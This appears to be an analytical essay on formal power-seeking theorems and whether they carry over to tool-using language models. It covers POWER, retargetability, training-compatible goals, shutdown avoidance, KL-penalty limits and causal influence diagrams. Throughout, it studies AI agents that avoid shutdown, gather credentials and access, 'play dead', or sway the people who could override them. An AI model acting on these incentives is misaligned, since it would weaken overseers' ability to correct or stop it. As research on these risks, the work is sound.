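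Alexander Turner, who developed much of this theory, gives an example from tic-tac-toe in his essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. Five of a player's six moves end the game, and the sixth leaves five possible final boards. When the reward function is drawn at random, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. Prolonging the game is therefore the single move most likely to be optimal, but the optimal move is just as likely to be one of the five that end the game.

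This calculation doesn't require external state. A model that ends its response now can produce only one finished text, while a model that writes another word can still produce thousands. If rewards for finished texts were drawn at random, continuing would be the better choice under most draws, though no real verifier scores texts at random.

### POWER as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They attach rewards to states and start with a probability distribution over reward functions R. Their measure, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

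POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V\*_R(s, γ) is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and E averages over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into a per-step average, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of k rewards averages k/(k + 1). End state W offers no choice, so its POWER is ½. The state in which the agent has just obtained write access lets it choose among three end states, so that state's POWER is ¾. Turner and colleagues describe one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average, so requesting access seeks more POWER than stopping.

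An optimal agent eventually gives up POWER, much as people acquire money in order to spend it. Once the agent saves configuration X, it has no choices left and its POWER falls to ½.

The action that seeks more POWER is also not always the one that is optimal more often. In an example from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and another to a state with a POWER of ⅔, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages how good the best available outcome is across reward functions, rather than counting how many of them make an action optimal.

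### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only W, W would have the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by examining what happens when the same rewards are assigned to different states.

A *permutation* of a reward function swaps which states get which rewards, and the function's *orbit* is the set of all its permuted versions. Suppose W, X, Y and Z have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Permuting these rewards gives 24 versions. Stopping is the better choice in the six that put the 4 on W, and requesting access is better in the other 18.

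In the theorems, action a is optimal over action b for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour a as strictly favour b. The same definition applies to permuted distributions. It is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. The theorems therefore add conditions under which the reverse claim is false, which means that in at least one orbit, more versions strictly favour a than strictly favour b.

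The count also weights each version equally, however likely a developer is to choose it. A developer who wants the settings left alone will choose one of the six versions that favour stopping. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

### Keeping options open

The first main result holds at every discount rate. For each policy, Turner and colleagues record the discounted time the agent spends in each state. The result compares two actions, a and b, available in the same state. Its central condition is that the records available after a include a copy of all those available after b, made by swapping some pairs of states.

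Two further conditions apply, one to each half of the conclusion:

- If the agent cannot return to its starting state after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states behind a and b only by taking those actions (or equivalent ones) at the start, then a is optimal over b for most reward functions.

The server example doesn't quite meet the central condition, because stopping reaches an end state one step sooner than requesting access and saving a configuration. If stopping also took an intermediate step, such as closing the log, we could swap that step with the state of having access, and W with X, and the records after stopping would become some of the records after a request. Requesting access would then be optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate.

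### Larger sets of end states

Exact matches along the whole path are rare, so the other main result does not depend on the path. It applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and compares the long-run patterns they can settle into, such as staying in one state or cycling among several.

Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with a pattern outside the two sets that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then, for most reward functions, it is optimal to end up in the larger set rather than the smaller one. The server example meets these conditions as it stands, since {X, Y, Z} contains a copy of {W}.

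It follows that such agents tend not to settle in any given state if they could stay in another. For a robot in a room, this means only that it tends not to remain forever in a given spot, although it may pass through. But an agent that enters a state it can never leave has settled there. If a model represents shutdown as such a state, and the agent could settle elsewhere, then optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to a "game over" screen, most reward functions over game screens therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

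Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Their model contains no other agents whose goals could conflict with the first agent's.

The original theorems didn't guarantee how large a majority would be. Turner's essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a lower bound. If the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. With one end state against three, the bound is again three quarters. With two against five, the larger set has room for only two separate copies, so the bound is two thirds, although independent draws would give five sevenths.

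### Copying and merging states

The count depends on what the model treats as one state. Suppose the agent can leave any of nine messages when it stops, and the reward function can assign each resulting state a different reward. Stopping now leads to nine end states and requesting access to three, so requesting access is optimal in only a quarter of draws. If the agent can also leave any of the nine messages after saving a configuration, requesting access leads to 27 end states against nine for stopping, and the figure returns to three quarters. If instead the reward function must give X, Y and Z the same reward, they effectively count as one state and the figure falls to half.

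Some critics concluded that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the task and the way the agent encodes its observations determine the states. In Pac-Man, "game over" is one screen, so treating it as millions of states would misdescribe the encoding. If reward functions could distinguish millions of "game over" screens, most reward functions would favour dying.

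This answers the objection that anyone can choose any count for a given system. It also means that two systems with different encodings can have opposite tendencies in the same situation. The essay quotes an awkward case in which the state includes a blog that records everything the agent has done. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, and all states can have the same POWER. This matters for language models because their history is also such a record.

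Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this count. If a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state, the same theorem favours entering that network and never leaving.

### Decision rules that can be redirected

Real training rarely produces optimal policies. In 2023, Turner added a note to both essays on power-seeking, calling them technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and produces a probability for each outcome.

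Such a procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single permutation turns every θ that favours A (makes A more likely than B) into one that favours B. Each version of θ that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many versions favour B as A. If n permutations do this and never produce the same version twice, at least n times as many versions favour B as A.

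In a simplified Pac-Man game, the player can be caught by a ghost, reach an apple or reach a cherry. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order gives six versions of the game. The table shows how many versions make each kind of outcome more likely under different decision rules.

| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
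| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring higher utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A rule that chooses the option with the highest utility is retargetable. Whenever the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the apple's or the cherry's makes the rule choose that fruit instead. A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the utilities never changes its choice.

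An agent that chooses at random also tends towards fruit, and therefore survival, only because two of the three outcomes require it. So "tends to seek power" here describes which outcomes a procedure usually produces, and does not imply that the agent aims to gain power.

What the parameter assigns rewards to also matters. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions. Suppose only "down" avoids death. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will pick a fatal one in four fifths of the permuted versions of the parameter, because the permutations swap rewards among the actions rather than among their later consequences.

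Now suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, while swords, torches and amulets are elsewhere. If every item has a positive weight, the versions of the reward that make an optimal player leave the room outnumber those that make it stay by at least three to one.

Whether this carries over to a learned policy depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never got the first key, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere could not redirect it. Go-Explore, which later solved the game, could discover those items and is probably much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since developers want algorithms that can learn many tasks. A poor algorithm can therefore fail to produce power-seeking because it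 doesn't learn anything that requires it.

### Goals compatible with training

A count of all permutations includes reward functions that would have produced different behaviour during training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the count to the *training-compatible goal set*, which is the set of reward functions for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training.

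In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior was consistent with either a goal of reaching the coin or a goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a state it never visited during training. One action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, which was also absent from training, and the others keep the agent running. They make the following assumptions:

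- the agent has learned a goal, which they treat as a reward function, and acts optimally for it;
- every training-compatible goal is equally likely to be the one it learned;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward;
- the agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it visited in training;
- the discount factor is high enough for the agent to gain from revisiting at least one state it can reach.

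The new states played no part in training, so permuting their rewards gives another reward function in the training-compatible set. The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with the rewards of states that the agent can revisit. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect a revisitable state's reward many times.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can move to a certain state and stay there. The discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutdown has a reward of 8 and the other state has 0.5, shutting down is better because it is worth 8 and staying on is worth 5. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on better, since it is then worth 80 and shutting down is worth 0.5. If the agent can reach n states like this, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

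Counting the shutdown reward only once makes shutdown less attractive than in Turner and colleagues' model, where an agent keeps collecting the reward of its end state. The proof also assumes that new rewards cannot affect which actions were best in training, but they could if a different action in training would have led to one of the new states.

The result depends even more on the equal-likelihood assumption. Training may favour goals that treat familiar and new situations alike, such as "stop whenever a user asks". The assumption makes such a goal no more likely than one that assigns the same rewards in training but arbitrary rewards everywhere else. Krakovna and Kramar leave examining and relaxing these assumptions to future work.

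### How strongly does power converge?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a model without rewards or training. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes, and it maximises the expected utility of that outcome. Each plan produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent is more powerful in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries in the first.

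Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every range of utilities some probability, and give zero probability to the agent being indifferent among all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

A ranking of positions is *weakly convergent* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely convergent* if it does so with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. The table compares four definitions of greater power.

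| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | strict |
| every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | absolute |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | weak |
| a relabelled copy, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | strict |

Extra lotteries may be useless, which is why a relabelled copy with additions gives only weak convergence. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Another path offers a choice between (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). The second path offers more lotteries, but both make outcome 2 the most likely. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely.

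These definitions cover information as well as resources. An agent can ignore information, so gathering it never makes the agent less powerful if doing so uses no resources. Survival usually counts as a gain in power too, provided a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever outcome would have happened without it. Money or computing power may give an agent better options whatever its goals, though Tarsney notes that this takes more idealisation. When a position is better whatever the agent's goals, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

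But most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and no definition of power can rank all the resulting positions in a way that predicts which one a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome and gives the remaining three equal probabilities. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, with ⅙ for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest expects a utility of 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest expects ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. So which position random agents usually prefer depends on which kind of agent is more common.

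Tarsney concludes that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining *absolute power* or something close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position has higher expected utility for any agent. An agent may still decline to pursue it if the attempt would require large sacrifices or its current prospects are already good. If even the strongest agents have many rivals and seeking power carries serious risks, the theorem may predict little about what they do.

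An agent can have even absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. Each would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### What each result assumes

| Result | Agent | Goals | Environment |
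|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, keeping options open | optimal at any discount rate | every permutation of a reward function over states counts equally | finite and fully visible; one action's possible paths include a copy of the other's |
| Turner and colleagues, larger sets of end states | maximises average reward | the same | finite and fully visible; one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of the other and neither overlaps with the rest |
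| Turner and Tadepalli | any retargetable decision rule | every allowed permutation of the rule's parameters counts equally | no particular decision process; permutations must redirect choices to the larger set |
| Krakovna and Kramar | optimal for a learned goal, with a high discount factor | all training-compatible goals are equally likely; no negative rewards | finite; a new state with no route back to training states; shutdown rewarded once |
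| Tarsney | maximises expected utility | random utilities for final outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance | a finite tree of choices and chance events; predicts only when power ranks the options |

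## Do the power-seeking theorems apply to language models that use tools?

A language model that uses tools meets few of these assumptions exactly. It sees a server's replies but not the server's state, nobody can list every outcome it might cause, and its developers choose rewards for particular tasks. A small example shows that some of these mismatches matter much less than others.

### A credential that opens three outcomes

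Suppose a server has two optional features, backups and remote login, and both are off. An agent has exactly three turns. On the first, it either fetches a credential from a password store or writes a note. On each of the other two, it must enter either "enable backups" or "enable remote login". The commands work if the agent has the credential. Otherwise the server replies "denied". The reward comes at the end and depends only on the final settings.

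With the credential, the agent can reach three final settings: backups only, remote login only, or both. Without it, both features stay off. If the four settings have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them, and fetching the credential is optimal in 18. The theorem about larger sets of end states therefore predicts that an optimal agent will fetch the credential under three quarters of the assignments. The agent fetches it only to reach the settings it makes available.

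*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measured a similar effect on a simulated shop-administration site. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. Over 182 trajectories, typing a valid username or password averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for an invalid one. Neither step earned a reward. This confirms that logging in opens up options, but it doesn't show that the agents logged in for that reason.

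### What counts as a state

The three-quarters figure assumes that the reward depends only on the final setting. The table shows what happens in the same environment if independent random rewards depend on other things.

| What the reward distinguishes | Outcomes with the credential | Outcomes without it | Rewards that favour fetching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command and reply | 4 | 4 | 50% |
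| Replies only | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Final settings only | 3 | 1 | 75% |

In the top row, the credential makes no difference, because an agent without it can still type either command on each turn, and a refused request for backups is a different history from a refused request for remote login. The same is true of any deterministic environment that accepts the same number of commands on every turn. Under most arbitrary rewards over whole histories, an optimal agent would type seemingly random commands and have no particular tendency to gather resources.

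Allowing a model to stop early changes the count again. Suppose a model without tools writes up to three letters, each *a* or *b*, and may stop at any point, even before the first letter. Stopping at once produces only the empty string. Continuing can produce 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings, so continuing is optimal for 14 out of 15 random rewards. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, over 99.99% of possible responses have the maximum length, so writing up to the limit is optimal for almost every random reward.

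That result is only about length. The model is no more likely to start with *a* than with *b*, and neither letter gives it a resource. If every response must have exactly three letters, each first letter leads to four strings, so counting strings gives no reason to expect one letter over the other.

A history is still the right state for choosing actions, because it contains everything the agent has seen. But the count includes only outcomes that can receive different rewards. A program that checks a database or runs tests at the end of a task usually ignores most of the history, so ordinary agentic training is closest to the bottom row, where the count does reflect resources.

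Thorstad's Dreamland objection also rests on this dependence on states. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If each of these states counts separately, developers could make agents safe by adding enough of them. If a sensible agent would instead see that they are all much like shutdown, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

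The best reply is to count outcomes as different only when actual rewards differ between them. A verifier that checks the server's settings gives the same score however many sheep the agent has counted. This avoids the absurd result, but it requires knowing something about the rewards before counting, so the argument no longer covers arbitrary goals.

### Hidden facts and unknown options

Partial observation doesn't always reduce how often fetching the credential is optimal. Suppose the credential works on only 90% of servers, and the agent can't tell which. When it fails, both features stay off. If r is the reward for the best setting that the credential makes available and w is the reward for leaving both features off, fetching the credential has an expected reward of 0.9r + 0.1w. This is greater than w exactly when r is greater than w, so fetching it is still optimal in three quarters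 of cases.

More generally, we can compare the lotteries over outcomes that each action makes available, whether or not the agent sees the state. But the theorems apply only if one set of lotteries contains a copy of the other, and hidden facts can prevent this. If a failed credential locked the server, every lottery available after fetching the credential would include a 10% chance of a locked server. Relabelling the outcomes would not make any of these lotteries match the option of leaving both features off with certainty.

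The assumption of a finite state graph is harder to check. Limits on context length and the number of turns make the number of possible texts finite, but the users and computer systems outside the text may have too many states to list in practice. Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply their main result to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

An optimal policy also exploits every option in the graph, including ones a trained model has never discovered. If the model never finds the password store, it encounters only one final setting during training.

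### A few real tasks instead of every reward

Developers reward a small and unusual set of outcomes. Many verifiers give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so several final settings may earn the same reward. Suppose a verifier accepts k of the four settings, chosen at random, and fetching the credential carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent should fetch it only if the verifier rejects the original settings, which happens with probability 1 − k/4. This probability falls from 75% when the verifier accepts one setting to 25% when it accepts three.

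Real tasks aren't random either. A language model typically trains on many tasks at once, and the prompt specifies which one to do. If 900 of 1,000 prompts are for a report on the current settings and 100 are for backups, the credential is useful in 10% of tasks. If all 1,000 are for a change to the settings, it is useful in every task. The theorem's 75% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of real tasks in which the credential is useful.

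For a fixed set of tasks, then, developers can learn more by counting how often the credential helps than by permuting rewards. The theorem is more useful when nobody knows the tasks in advance, as with a general assistant. Even then, it only identifies which kinds of access would be useful for many purposes. How often that access is useful depends on the actual mix of requests.

### How far can training redirect a pretrained model?

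Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires only that changing the reward can redirect the agent's choices. Pretraining limits this because a language model starts with strong tendencies. A KL penalty makes the limit explicit. In a deterministic environment, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each outcome o a probability proportional to

π₀(o) · exp( R(o)/β )

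where π₀(o) is its probability under the reference model and R(o) is its reward. Suppose β = 0.1, and the reward is 1 for one setting and 0 for the rest. Training then multiplies the odds of the rewarded setting by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model ends up with only backups enabled once in 1,000 attempts, rewarding that outcome raises the figure to about 96%. If it does so once in a million attempts, the figure reaches only about 2%.

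A model that starts with a one-in-a-million probability of choosing each setting that needs the credential will therefore nearly always leave both features off, whichever setting developers reward. It behaves like the rule in the Pac-Man example that always chose the ghost. If the penalty is weakened to β = 0.05, the multiplier rises to about 485 million, and the same model would almost always end up with the rewarded setting.

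Many developers use no KL penalty, but training can still reinforce only what the model tries. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear less than once on average in 640,000 attempts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes conflicting evidence on how strict this limit is. One study concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps models find solutions more efficiently but keeps them within the base model's range. Another found that long training in which the policy is periodically reset could produce strategies absent from the base model.

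Pretraining may thus keep a model from using strange or elaborate ways of gaining power but do little to prevent ordinary ones. Asking for access, looking up a password and saving a copy of a file are common in the text that models learn from.

Redirecting a model's behaviour is also different from giving it the reward as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli caution in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. Turner had argued separately that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. If developers reward a model for enabling backups, it could learn to make servers safer, to follow instructions or to type a familiar command. Each of these can lead to different behaviour on a server where backups are already on.

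The retargetability result partly avoids this problem because it treats retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. One could test the process by training the same model four times in the credential environment, rewarding a different final setting each time. If each trained model produced the setting it was rewarded for, the process would be retargetable in that environment, whatever goals the models had learned. The test would not show how the models behave in other environments.

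### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Even if the theorems applied fully, an agent that keeps its options open would not necessarily threaten anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

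He specifically disputes the step in Turner and colleagues' paper from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense, which they offer as a conjecture. If an agent were already trying to disempower people, its tendency to avoid shutdown would be a reason to doubt that they could simply switch it off, but that tendency is no reason to think an agent would try to disempower them in the first place.

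Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. First, an agent might take resources from people to protect its options. But he cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering humans could also close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Second, seeking POWER might itself be dangerous power-seeking. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might seek it to save whales. Similarly, the agent in the credential environment may fetch the credential just to turn on backups.

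Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes an argument that does not depend on counting goals. In its simplest form, an agent gets value X if it finishes its goal and nothing if people stop it, which happens with probability p. Its expected value is (1 − p)X, so anything that lowers p without other drawbacks is an improvement, whatever the goal. The argument holds only if the agent treats its goal as settled, sees no benefit in correction, and has a goal that does not depend on the welfare of the people who can stop it.

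Clark then extends the argument to goals that include human welfare. Such a goal gives the agent a reason not to harm people, but the agent may still benefit from influencing the few people who can override it so that they never do. This could weaken human control without harming anyone's welfare. The extension addresses part of Thorstad's gap, because the argument for loss of control no longer requires an agent that is indifferent to people.

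The size of the incentive remains an open question, and Clark concedes that knowing only its direction is not enough to make a prediction. If people would stop the agent 1% of the time and completing the task earns a reward of 1, eliminating that risk raises the expected reward by at most 0.01. The repair task's penalty of 0.1 per extra turn is ten times that maximum gain, so spending even one extra turn on eliminating the risk would lower the expected reward.

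### Are shutdown-avoiding goals equally likely?

Thorstad also objects that we can't learn what an actual agent will do by permuting its reward function. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to permute those values, 18 make a crime the best choice. But he could not easily have ended up with most of these permuted values, and adding more crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

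A comment on Turner's essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* defends counting with an example from physics. Two equal gas containers are joined by an open door. Anyone who closes the door will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles could trap more, but that doesn't make the count a bad explanation of what normally happens.

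The commenter was defending a different claim, that most plans for achieving some very difficult goals are dangerous. They left open whether AI resembles the gas. Turner replied that any such claim still depends on how people or machines generate the plans. The gas analogy is weakest on this point, because developers select data and rewards to make some behaviour more likely than the rest, whereas the mixing of gas particles gives physicists a reason to treat arrangements as equally likely.

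Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. Suppose an agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, and then finds an unattended albino snake. Under the assumption, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than an otherwise identical goal that favours stealing the snake. Thorstad replies that modern networks learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases.

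Krakovna and Kramar's argument can survive some departure from equality. Each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it. If training makes the shutdown goal at most c times as likely as each partner, the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least

n/(n + c).

With nine partners, this is 90% when c = 1, 50% when c = 9 and less than 1% when c = 1,000. The dispute is therefore about how strongly training favours a goal such as "stop when a user asks" over goals that fit the training data equally well, which neither side estimates.

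As part of his evidence that the preference is strong, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it doesn't show what a model would do after training with tools.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that does not count goals. In it, an agent can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when it keeps running will prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad challenges the assumption that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that respects people's wishes may care a great deal about interfering if someone has just asked it to stop.

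A request to shut down can change an agent's choice even if the agent cares only about results, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose continuing is worth 1 if all is well and −50 if there is a serious fault, while shutting down is worth 0. With a 1% chance of a fault, the expected value of continuing is 0.49, so the agent should continue. If a request to shut down raises that chance to 10%, the expected value falls to −4.1 and the agent should shut down.

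Thorstad acknowledges that defenders could assume an agent that is badly confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them, but says they would have to argue for this assumption. Agentic training offers some support for it. A reward that checks only whether the task is complete includes no −50 penalty for the fault, so any concern about the fault has to come from pretraining or from other rewards.

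### Small changes to a safe setting

Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns an agent in a new situation that shares no states with training. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) instead studies whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a very similar one.

If near-optimal agents shut down in one environment, they usually also shut down in similar ones. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it does not "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, such as a suspended process with a timer that restarts it. An arbitrarily small change to the environment that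 adds such a state can break the guarantee.

Gunter and colleagues' other result covers language models and makes no assumption about optimality. The states are embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its input, together with facts that the model can't see. The actions are tokens. If the embeddings and transition probabilities change slightly, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by at most the size of the change multiplied by

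(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of shutdown states).

The guarantee is weakest for long agentic tasks, because λ is close to 1 when the agent takes a long time to shut down. With λ = 0.9 and one shutdown state, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability by at most 0.11, provided the change is small enough for the theorem to apply. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100 and the limit for the same change is above 1, so it doesn't constrain the probability at all.

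Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be too loose to be useful in practice. They also count an agent as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists at first, and they leave the effect of a KL penalty to future work. More capable models are better at telling a test from real use, so their embeddings of the two will be further apart, perhaps too far for the guarantee to apply.

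## Which parts of the world does training give an agent reason to control?

The power-seeking theorems count over many reward functions because they assume that nobody knows the agent's task in advance. During training, developers know the task and the reward, and usually much of what the agent can affect. They can therefore use *causal influence diagrams* to look for the variables that the agent could use as a means to this reward.

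### Decisions, chance variables and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A *decision node* stands for a choice the agent makes, and a *utility node* for a quantity the agent is trained to maximise. All other variables are *chance nodes*. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the agent sees that variable before it chooses.

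Influence diagrams began as a way to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict how systems trained on a given objective would behave. In one of its examples, a system recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The diagram has arrows from the posts to the user's opinions, and from both to the clicks.

The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds the quantities. Every variable gets its own random input, independent of the others, and every variable except the decision gets a function that computes it from that input and the variables with arrows into it. The decision has no function until someone chooses a policy.

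Given a policy, we can rerun an episode with the same random inputs and change one thing. For example, we can calculate how often a user would have clicked on one post if they had held the opinions that a different post would have given them.

The definition of an *instrumental control incentive* uses this kind of calculation. Let X be a variable and U the total utility. X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value but everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative choice d gives

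E[ U(X_d) | what the agent sees ] ≠ E[ U | what the agent sees ].

In other words, the agent's utility depends on how its choice affects X, separately from everything else the choice affects.

Suppose the repair agent knows the fault and only has to decide whether to request write access before applying the fix. As before, a request reduces the reward by 0.1, and a fraction q of fixes need access. In the fourth column of the table, the agent makes its best choice and takes any penalty for it, but has the access it would have had under the other choice.

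| q | Best choice | Expected utility | Utility with access switched | Incentive on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | request, then fix | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes |
| 0.05 | fix at once | 0.95 | 1.00 | yes |
| 0 | fix at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |

In the middle row, the agent has an incentive to control access even though the best policy at this cost never requests it. So an instrumental control incentive on a variable doesn't imply that an optimal agent will act to control that variable.

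Everitt and colleagues prove that we can test for these incentives using only the graph. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's choice can't change X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X can't change the utility. When both paths exist, the proof constructs a model with the given graph in which the incentive exists. "Admits" therefore means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive. All three rows of the table have the same graph, but the last has no incentive.

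### Controlling a variable and responding to it

Two related concepts are easy to confuse with a control incentive. The table gives the graphical test for each. The last two tests start by deleting any observation that, according to the graph, can't help the agent choose.

| Concept | Meaning | Test for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | utility depends on how the agent's choice affects X | a path from the decision through X to utility |
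| Value of control | the agent could do better if it could set X itself | a path from X to utility |
| Response incentive | every optimal policy would sometimes choose differently if X were different | a path from X to the decision |

Suppose the repair agent has read the log that is right 80% of the time and must choose a fix. The fault has value of control, because the agent would always succeed if it could make every fault an A. The fault also has a response incentive, because a different fault would tend to produce a different log entry and so a different fix. But the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the fault, because choosing a fix can't change which fault occurred.

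The log entry also has value of control because a more accurate log would lead to better fixes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an early version of this work, distinguishes such incentives for better information from incentives for direct control.

Some response incentives are desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that we may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. An incentive to control whether anyone presses the button would be undesirable.

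### Three training set-ups as diagrams

The simplest case is a single response that a fixed verifier compares with a reference answer:

prompt → response → score ← reference answer

The prompt also has an arrow to the score, because it determines what counts as a good response. Only the score passes the test. The prompt and the reference answer fail because the response can't change them. The reference answer still has value of control, since a model that could rewrite it would always get full marks.

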